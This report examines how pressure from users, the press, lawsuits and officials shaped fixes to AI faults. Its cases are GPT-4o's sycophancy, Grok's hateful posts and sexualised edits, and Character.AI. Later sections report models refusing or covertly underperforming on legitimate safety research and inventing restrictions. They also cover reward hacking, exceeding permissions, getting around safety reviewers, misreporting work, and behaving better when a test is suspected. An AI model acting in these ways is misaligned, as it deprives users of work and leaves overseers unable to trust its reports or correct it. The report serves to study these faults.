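*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reported that OpenAI's growing reliance on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A longer version, reprinted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes the training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same request and recorded which they preferred. Staff called the training method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on it said OpenAI trained a language model to make the same choices as users, then trained the chatbot to get the highest possible score from that model.

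With enough data, training can pick up preferences too slight for anyone to notice. As an invented example, suppose users choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 52% of the time. Chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points in 100 comparisons, which is enough to hide the preference, but by only 0.05 points in a million. Training on a score based on these choices then makes answers more flattering for everyone, including users who chose the blunter one.

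Before GPT-4o's release, versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on these choices were hardly better than others on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on LMArena's public ranking. After its release, GPT-4o topped that ranking, and OpenAI's dashboards showed a rise in daily users that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using them in later updates. All of this comes from unnamed people, though the Journal also saw a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked user signals directly to LMArena results.

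### The update called HH

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues had seen no reason to care. By April 2025, daily and weekly retention had become an important measure.

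Engineers built many candidates for that month's update and kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a candidate called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Managers chose to release it anyway.

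OpenAI began rolling out HH on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon made fun of it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Engineers edited ChatGPT's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours.

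OpenAI's published accounts and the Times's investigation agree on most of this, but they differ on what the testers had noticed:

| | OpenAI | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | Trial users liked the update | Users preferred HH and returned more often (four employees) |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy | The tone team objected to the flattery (one member) and opened a Slack channel about it (three employees) |
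| Reason for release | Positive signals from trial users | Performance metrics won out over the testers' impressions |
| Cause | Several changes combined, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Too much weight in training on exchanges that users had liked |
| Version restored | "More balanced" | Also sycophantic, as a public post by Altman implies |

Both versions of the second point could be literally true. OpenAI was describing its hands-on testing, and the Slack discussion may have taken place outside it. The company also acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Only internal messages could show whether the testers had identified the flattery. If they had, managers overruled a correct warning because the usage figures were good. If the testers had only a vague sense of unease, the main problem was that OpenAI lacked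 a way to measure flattery.

The finding about users returning daily also relies on unnamed employees, and OpenAI hasn't published it. Both newspapers have possible conflicts of interest, since the Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023 and the Journal's owner licenses content to it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction might catch flattery that people tire of, but a small trial would probably still miss rare, severe harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In a trial group of 10,000, that is seven people. A version that raised the rate by half would add three or four more, which is well within normal variation. OpenAI also wasn't searching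 conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI rolled back from HH to GG, an update from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it went no further back because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A later Journal story, which To Vima reprints, also describes the restored model as sycophantic. GG contained both the flattery and the better mathematics, so OpenAI could not easily withdraw one without the other.

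The older training on head-to-head choices may explain why the rollback did so little. That training predated GPT-4o's release, whereas OpenAI blamed a reward for thumbs-up clicks that it introduced in April. Withdrawing HH removed the new reward's effects but not those of the earlier training. OpenAI also edited the restored model's instructions, but later acknowledged that such edits affect a model less than further training does.

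The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the notorious HH update, so that update can't have caused his death. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

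How far ChatGPT caused these crises is still disputed. Some doctors think a chatbot that validates everything can trigger or worsen delusions. OpenAI and others consider the question open and point out that some of these people might have become ill anyway. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. This result fits either explanation, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more.

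### GPT-5 and the backlash

The next default model, GPT-5, came out on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. Training therefore now directly penalised flattery, even when it pleased users.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, without notice. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, but Willison noted when the model disappeared that suddenly losing an adviser they relied on could hurt users too.

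Some of the attachment to GPT-4o may have come from familiarity rather than a preference for its answers. An anonymous programmer built a website where people could compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which, and VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These were volunteers judging single answers, so the results are weak evidence about companionship over several months. They do suggest that fewer people preferred GPT-4o's answers than the anger online implied.

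Restoring GPT-4o gave a vocal group of paying customers what they wanted, but some of them may have been the people it served worst. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 arrived. Transcripts in the lawsuit show his relief when GPT-4o returned. An A/B test would have counted him as a retained user, but GPT-4o told him that GPT-5 didn't love him as it did, and he later killed himself.

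### Code Orange and code red

OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red alerts to show staff how urgent a problem is, as Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* explains. In spring 2025 it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more people to the problem. In October it declared another over growth.

The second alert came in the same month as a safety update. More than 170 mental health experts had helped OpenAI train GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, and OpenAI reported that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Google's Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in the app store. Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end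 of the year. The Times attributed this account to four employees who could see the message, which OpenAI has not published.

Altman had by then said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality, such as "candid" or "quirky", and he promised erotic conversations for adults.

In November Google's Gemini 3 passed OpenAI's models on LMArena, and in early December Altman declared a "code red". *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes it as an eight-week effort to fend off Google. Staff were to pause side projects, including the video generator Sora, and improve ChatGPT. In his memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and named the top of LMArena as one place OpenAI should be. He also asked for more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw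 on past conversations and match a user's tone.

Just over seven months after withdrawing HH, OpenAI returned to the kind of training signal that had contributed to the problem, and rivalry was the stated reason. This time it had tests for sycophancy, which it had lacked in April. OpenAI also told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback could not become too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback against expert review. Whether these measures were enough depends on how the later models behaved.

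### Why GPT-4o was retired

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth its admirers had missed. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Estimates of the number of people who used it also vary, from about 100,000 (Fortune, 2026) to possibly several hundred thousand (the Journal).

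People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was OpenAI officials' difficulty in containing the model's potential for harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the lawsuits had forced OpenAI to act. These explanations are compatible, and public evidence doesn't show which mattered most. Declining use would at least have made it easier for OpenAI to give in.

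More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep GPT-4o, one of which demanded Altman's retirement instead of the model's. A marketer in Arizona told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Benefits like this are as hard to verify as the harms, and a company that counts only complaints will miss them.

OpenAI learned to manage such changes more gently. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous model for three months. The new default drew more on what ChatGPT knew about each user but also asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

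### How flattering later versions are

On OpenAI's fixed test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests, the standard model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The training reward and the test may have shared a definition of sycophancy, so the model could have learned to avoid the flattery that OpenAI's grader detected while still flattering people in other ways.

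*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversations of 20 turns. Another AI model played users with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT app and graded each reply. GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, encouragement of delusions and harmful advice. This is close to OpenAI's estimate of the improvement, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely contradicted the user.

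Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the programming interface (API) as in the app. Most researchers test models through the API. When the team retested one model that way two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A published score may therefore not reflect what users see or how the same model behaves later in the year.

OpenAI has published less about the newest versions. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report on the August 2026 update of ChatGPT's default models, has no section on sycophancy. The closest test in the report is on emotional reliance, in which simulated users try to draw the model into long, unhealthy conversations. The table gives the share of messages that broke OpenAI's rules, along with the results of a similar test on self-harm.

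| ChatGPT model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 3.5% | 8.9% |

OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The only change it considers statistically significant is the rise in self-harm failures between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no matching rise in live trials. Results on emotional reliance haven't steadily improved, but the table provides no firm evidence that they have worsened.

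Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on choices with no correct answer, such as a cat's name. The paper compared how often each model agreed when asked "Is Luna the better choice?" and "Luna is the better choice, right?". GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed four percentage points more often in response to the second wording, GPT-4o eight points less often, and GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol each 28 points less often. This suggests that OpenAI's models have come to resist users who seek agreement.

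But this resistance depended on the wording. When a user announced a decision ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 48 points more often than with the neutral question. A leading question reveals the same preference as an announced decision, so the models may have learned during training to resist certain phrases, although Parikh can't tell whether they did. Yes-or-no questions about a cat's name also fail to capture what made GPT-4o notorious, since that model already resisted leading questions on this test.

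### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok replies publicly to posts on X. On 7 July 2025 its developer, Musk's company xAI, changed the instructions for these replies. The next day Grok praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Users circulated the posts, journalists reported them and the Anti-Defamation League condemned them. That afternoon xAI stopped Grok's written replies and began deleting posts.

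In an apology four days later, xAI said the problem had lasted 16 hours. It blamed instructions that told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to echo extremist users instead of refusing to join in. Musk described Grok as too eager to please. If xAI's account is right, this was also sycophancy, directed at hateful users. However, outsiders could not check the company's statement that the underlying model was not at fault.

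xAI deleted the instructions. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts and Poland's government announced a complaint to the European Commission, but both did so after xAI had already acted. Users and the press had been enough.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit any posted picture with Grok. Many users asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

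On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in replies. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general also began investigating on 14 January. The same day, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying subscribers.

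The fix had taken about three weeks and was incomplete. Reuters reporters asked the separate Grok chatbot to sexualise photographs of their colleagues, telling it that the colleagues had not consented. It complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 in late January.

Users and journalists had begun complaining weeks before the general restriction, so officials seem to have been decisive. The women in the photographs were not the customers requesting the edits, and they could not stop them by leaving X. The company also had a commercial reason to act slowly. The Washington Post reported in February, relying partly on unnamed employees, that Musk had pressed staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of time spent with Grok, and that downloads had risen sharply in January.

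### Character.AI and its young users

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters and talk to them, often for hours and often as friends or romantic partners. In the farewell study described earlier, about a quarter of its characters' replies to a goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February after becoming deeply attached to one of its characters. She alleged that the company had designed its product to be addictive and had failed to protect children. Other families sued too. The company continued to let teenagers use the product, but gave them a separate model and added warnings that characters were not real, reminders after an hour's use and reports for parents.

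In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, citing recent news reports and questions from regulators. The ban took full effect in late November, 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit. In January 2026 she and several other families agreed to settle with the company.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Lawsuits may have contributed, but they were not necessarily the main cause, since the app also had high computing costs and many users who paid nothing. According to TechSpot, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats.

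In early December a bidder won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI promised that the service would continue and that accounts and user data would move with it, except those of people under 18. The company's failure therefore didn't remove the behaviour, because adults can keep talking to the same kinds of characters and the buyer has paid for a product whose main asset is that people come back to it. The ban on chat for minors, which followed lawsuits and official pressure, had already changed the product more than the bankruptcy has so far.

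### What removed each behaviour

| Behaviour | Main change | Time taken | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme flattery in HH | Return to an earlier version | 4–5 days after the rollout began | Users |
| Flattery in the restored GPT-4o | GPT-5 as default, then retirement | About 4 months, then 6 more | Press, lawsuits and OpenAI's own staff |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | New instructions | 16 hours | Users and press |
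| Grok's sexualised edits | Restrictions on editing photographs | About 3 weeks, incompletely | Officials |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat with minors | Ban on users under 18 | 13 months after the first lawsuit | Lawsuits and officials |

The companies reacted fastest to faults that the public could see and mock or condemn, and severity mattered less. HH's praise for a cereal café did little damage and lasted less than a week, while the harm to people in long private conversations took months to reach the newspapers. Users often liked those conversations at the time, so they scored well on the usual measures.

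The cost of each fix is another explanation. xAI could delete a few lines of instructions, and OpenAI had an earlier model ready to restore. But replacing GPT-4o required new training and upset paying customers, and Character.AI had to give up a whole group of users. The most visible faults were also the cheapest to fix, so we can't separate the effects of cost and visibility with so few cases.

In three of the five cases, the company first tried a change that let most use of its product continue: OpenAI restored GG, X moved image requests behind a subscription, and Character.AI gave teenagers a gentler model. None of these changes was enough, and more pressure followed. A company has good reason to start with the smallest change that might end a scandal if it expects the scandal to pass.

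### Faults that caused no scandal

People chose these cases for their notoriety, so the cases can't show how often pressure works. Suppose models have 100 faults, and companies fix all ten that cause scandals but only 18 of the other 90. Someone who read only the case reports would conclude that companies always fix their faults, although they fixed only 28% of them.

Case reports can't measure how much harm a model causes. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o. But people came to the group because something had gone wrong, and ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Estimating how many crises the model caused would require a comparison with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

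A scandal may not have caused the improvement that followed it. In tests of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for the second generation, 1.83 for version 2.5 and 1.48 for the third. The rise was small by the usual statistical standard, but it reversed without a public outcry like the one over GPT-4o. OpenAI might have made GPT-5 somewhat less flattering even if nobody had mocked HH, especially as its staff were already working on tests for sycophancy.

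Better evidence would cover updates that nobody complained about, and some may emerge in court. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user retention, advertising and child safety, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that eight states have since sued the company over ChatGPT's safety. If the records include A/B results for both the updates OpenAI kept and those it dropped, investigators could check whether the company was more likely to keep the more flattering ones.

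## Safety tests across model generations: which faults are removed and which persist

Developers and outside evaluators run safety tests on successive models, so the tests can also track faults that caused no scandal. Developers publish many of the results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that scores from different cards usually cannot be compared, because the questions and graders keep changing. The best comparisons come from giving an old and a new model the same test.

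### Needless refusals

Customers notice immediately when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, so competition should reduce such refusals, and the available evidence suggests it has. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones did so less often.

OpenAI scores its models on how safely they handle harmful requests and how helpful they are with legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. It was also less likely to add judgemental caveats. The improvement on both measures suggests that Astra is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since making a model less careful can reduce needless refusals but would probably lower its safety score.

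Some refusals are useful. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models. On hard factual questions, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors. Users notice a refusal immediately but may never discover a confident mistake, so a developer that relies on complaints will hear more about refusals than about mistakes.

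OpenAI measures factual accuracy by checking whether a new model repeats errors that users reported in ChatGPT conversations. Astra repeated these errors significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no equally direct evidence that complaints caused the decline in refusals.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons still block some legitimate research, despite complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models. He added that Anthropic had spent months trying to make the filters more accurate, but would rather block harmless work than miss a real attempt to build a weapon. Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to stress its sacrifices. Still, competition for customers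 should weaken this kind of safeguard, since it mostly protects people other than the customers.

Average refusal rates can also hide differences between users. OpenAI trained Astra to be stricter with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so refusals could become more common for those users even as they become rarer overall.

### Cheating and exceeding instructions

Programmers eventually notice when a model writes code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Users complained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this, and Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in its own tests. In May 2025 it announced that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. The timing suggests complaints may have helped, but Anthropic might have reduced the problem anyway.

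OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a similar fault. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in about 1–2% of its test cases. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program run faster but tampered with the timer instead.

Models were still cheating a year later. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a study of five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, which the study defined as leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. UK AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to detect cheating may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when researchers later asked the models about what they had done,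 the models called it wrong less than half the time. The tasks differed from those behind METR's figure for o3, so the two sets of results don't show a trend.

OpenAI's card for Astra provides a better comparison, since both models took the same tests. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Test | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace software | Unwanted outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
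| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| A safety reviewer blocks an action | Retrying it or getting around the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Extremely hard hacking problems | Attacking a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |

In the workplace test, models used email, sales and other office programs. OpenAI made the task instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. On their own, added instructions on when to ask had already cut Sol's failures by more than half. Ordinary users get the version with these added instructions, so the improvement they experience is closer to five percentage points than fifteen.

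Astra also reported its work more honestly than Sol. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often.

OpenAI then replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

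The clearest outside pressure behind these improvements was an incident. Earlier OpenAI models, stuck on hard cybersecurity problems, had tried to get information about the test from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training. OpenAI also built the last test in the table, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a fall from 48% to zero. The card's figure for Sol is higher, probably because it is for maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI was therefore advertising its improvement on an embarrassing failure within weeks, without customers having to complain first.

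UK AISI's test gave the opposite result. It simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehaviour. In one comparison, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited its use.

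Astra often suspected that these challenges were simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. It might have behaved better if it had believed the targets were real. But if Astra acts differently when it suspects a test, it could also have behaved better than usual in OpenAI's test. Together, the two results give little reason to believe that Astra generally stays within its limits.

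Later versions didn't continue the improvement. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra. But thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that the company hoped to train the same base model further. A failed test can therefore remove a version without ending work on its base model. The card for GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, a fault that customers may not notice until later.

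### Gray Swan's tracker

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many developers on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
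| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little with so few scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's. But a single scenario can't explain why some models cheated in more than half their runs.

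The wide spread in cheating rates suggests that customers have not consistently punished cheating. If they had, a developer whose model cheats in most runs would have had to fix the problem or lose business to rivals that had shown a fix was possible. Customers may not notice the cheating, or they may accept it in exchange for a lower price. Google's Flash models are cheaper and faster than its main ones, and its two entries in the table are 55 points apart although both carry the company's reputation. The scenarios may also elicit cheating far more often than ordinary work does, in which case customers would have had less to punish.

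OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in an independent safety tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Both companies sell heavily used coding tools, and programmers can often detect cheating, so pressure from customers may partly explain the high rankings. But both companies also have large safety teams, and the tracker can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be whether models with poor scores lose business customers now that the scores are public.

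The best model on one benchmark isn't necessarily the best on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models.

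Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Public scores give developers a reason to fix faults that buyers couldn't otherwise see, but it may be easier to improve the score without fixing the fault. In an invented example, a model cheats in half its runs, both in the tracker's scenarios and in comparable real work. Its developer then trains it on tasks that closely resemble the scenarios, which cuts its published cheating rate to 5% but its rate in real work only to 45%.

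Gray Swan could detect this by keeping some scenarios secret and comparing scores on those with scores on the public ones. OpenAI takes a similar precaution in one of its tests of resistance to misuse, where half the attacks come from a program that it didn't use in training. But outsiders can't check secret scenarios, and buyers have to trust Gray Swan. The company does testing work with developers, including OpenAI, though it funds its public evaluations independently and controls what it publishes.

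### Safety research done badly without saying so

GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on the workplace test, but it had a fault that no published test had caught. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that Astra did worse work on safety research than on other research and often didn't tell the user.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that staff first noticed this on 20 August, two weeks before Astra's release. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after a switch to another model.

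To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like *capabilities research*, which aims to make models more able. OpenAI scored the work against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

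OpenAI then left out one group of runs after another to see what accounted for the difference.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to hide that it was withholding help | 4.7 |
| Also runs in which its reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Astra's doubts were therefore closely associated with its poor work, even when it didn't write down a decision to do less. The doubts may not have caused the poor work, since something else about the safety framing could produce both. But instructing Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which supports OpenAI's simplest explanation, that the model is overcautious. Some of the research involved tasks that look suspicious, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research,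 suggested that such work resembles what models learn to refuse but isn't bad enough for them to refuse openly.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the model's written reasoning. Even if the motive is harmless, the behaviour can mislead researchers into thinking that a safety method doesn't work. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

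The fault also appeared in everyday use at OpenAI. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The fault is probably more common than these rates suggest, because most of the gap in the experiment remained after OpenAI removed such explicit cases.

The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that one of its graders rated quiet withholding more favourably than an open refusal or the full work, but couldn't establish that this grader caused the gap. It also found a set of training examples that made models more likely to invent restrictions. Subtracting the effect of those examples from the finished model closed the gap, but further experiments didn't show that the examples alone could explain it.

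Pressure against refusals could go wrong if a developer counts only open refusals, because a model that agrees to help and then does less of the work would look like an improvement. There is no direct evidence that this happened with Astra, which still openly refused safety requests more often than capabilities requests (1.63% against 0.56%).

UK AISI had looked for sabotage of safety research before the release and found none. A single piece of weak work looks like an honest failure, and a pattern shows up only across many matched tasks. OpenAI's researchers were unusually able to notice a pattern because they knew the work well and could try a second model. An ordinary customer might conclude that the task was too hard, so competition would do little to remove the fault. OpenAI has a separate reason to fix it, since it uses its own models for safety research.

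### What a test selects for

When developers use a test to decide which versions to drop, they keep versions that behave well everywhere, but also versions that behave well only when they recognise a test. In a hypothetical set of 100 versions, 70 misbehave in a fifth of tempting tasks during real use, but ten of those 70 never misbehave in tests. The developer gives each version 20 tempting tasks and drops any that misbehaves even once. Each of the other 60, which misbehave as often in tests as in real use, has only a 1.2% chance of passing (0.8 to the power of 20).

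| Kind of version | Before the test | After the test, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 30 | 30 |
| Misbehaves everywhere | 60 | 0.7 |
| Misbehaves only outside tests | 10 | 10 |

The test cuts the share of versions that misbehave in real use from 70% to 26%. Nearly all the remaining bad versions can recognise tests, so more tests of the same kind won't find them. If none of the original versions could recognise a test, the same procedure would leave almost only good ones. The outcome therefore depends on which kinds of version exist at the start, as it did with flattery and usefulness.

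Training on the test's results raises the same problem, as Hendrycks warned. It may remove the behaviour everywhere or only where the model predicts it will be checked. Which of these happens may depend on how easy tests are to recognise.

OpenAI and Apollo saw signs of both in an earlier experiment with o3. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines *covert actions* as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Training o3 against one type of covert action reduced its rate of covert actions across 26 tests from 13.0% to 0.4%, so the effect extended to situations that the training hadn't covered. But o3 also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, in 4.5% of cases instead of 2.3%, and the researchers thought this probably explained part of the reduction. Such awareness can also grow without any training for good conduct, as it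 rose much more in an experimental OpenAI model trained only for capability.

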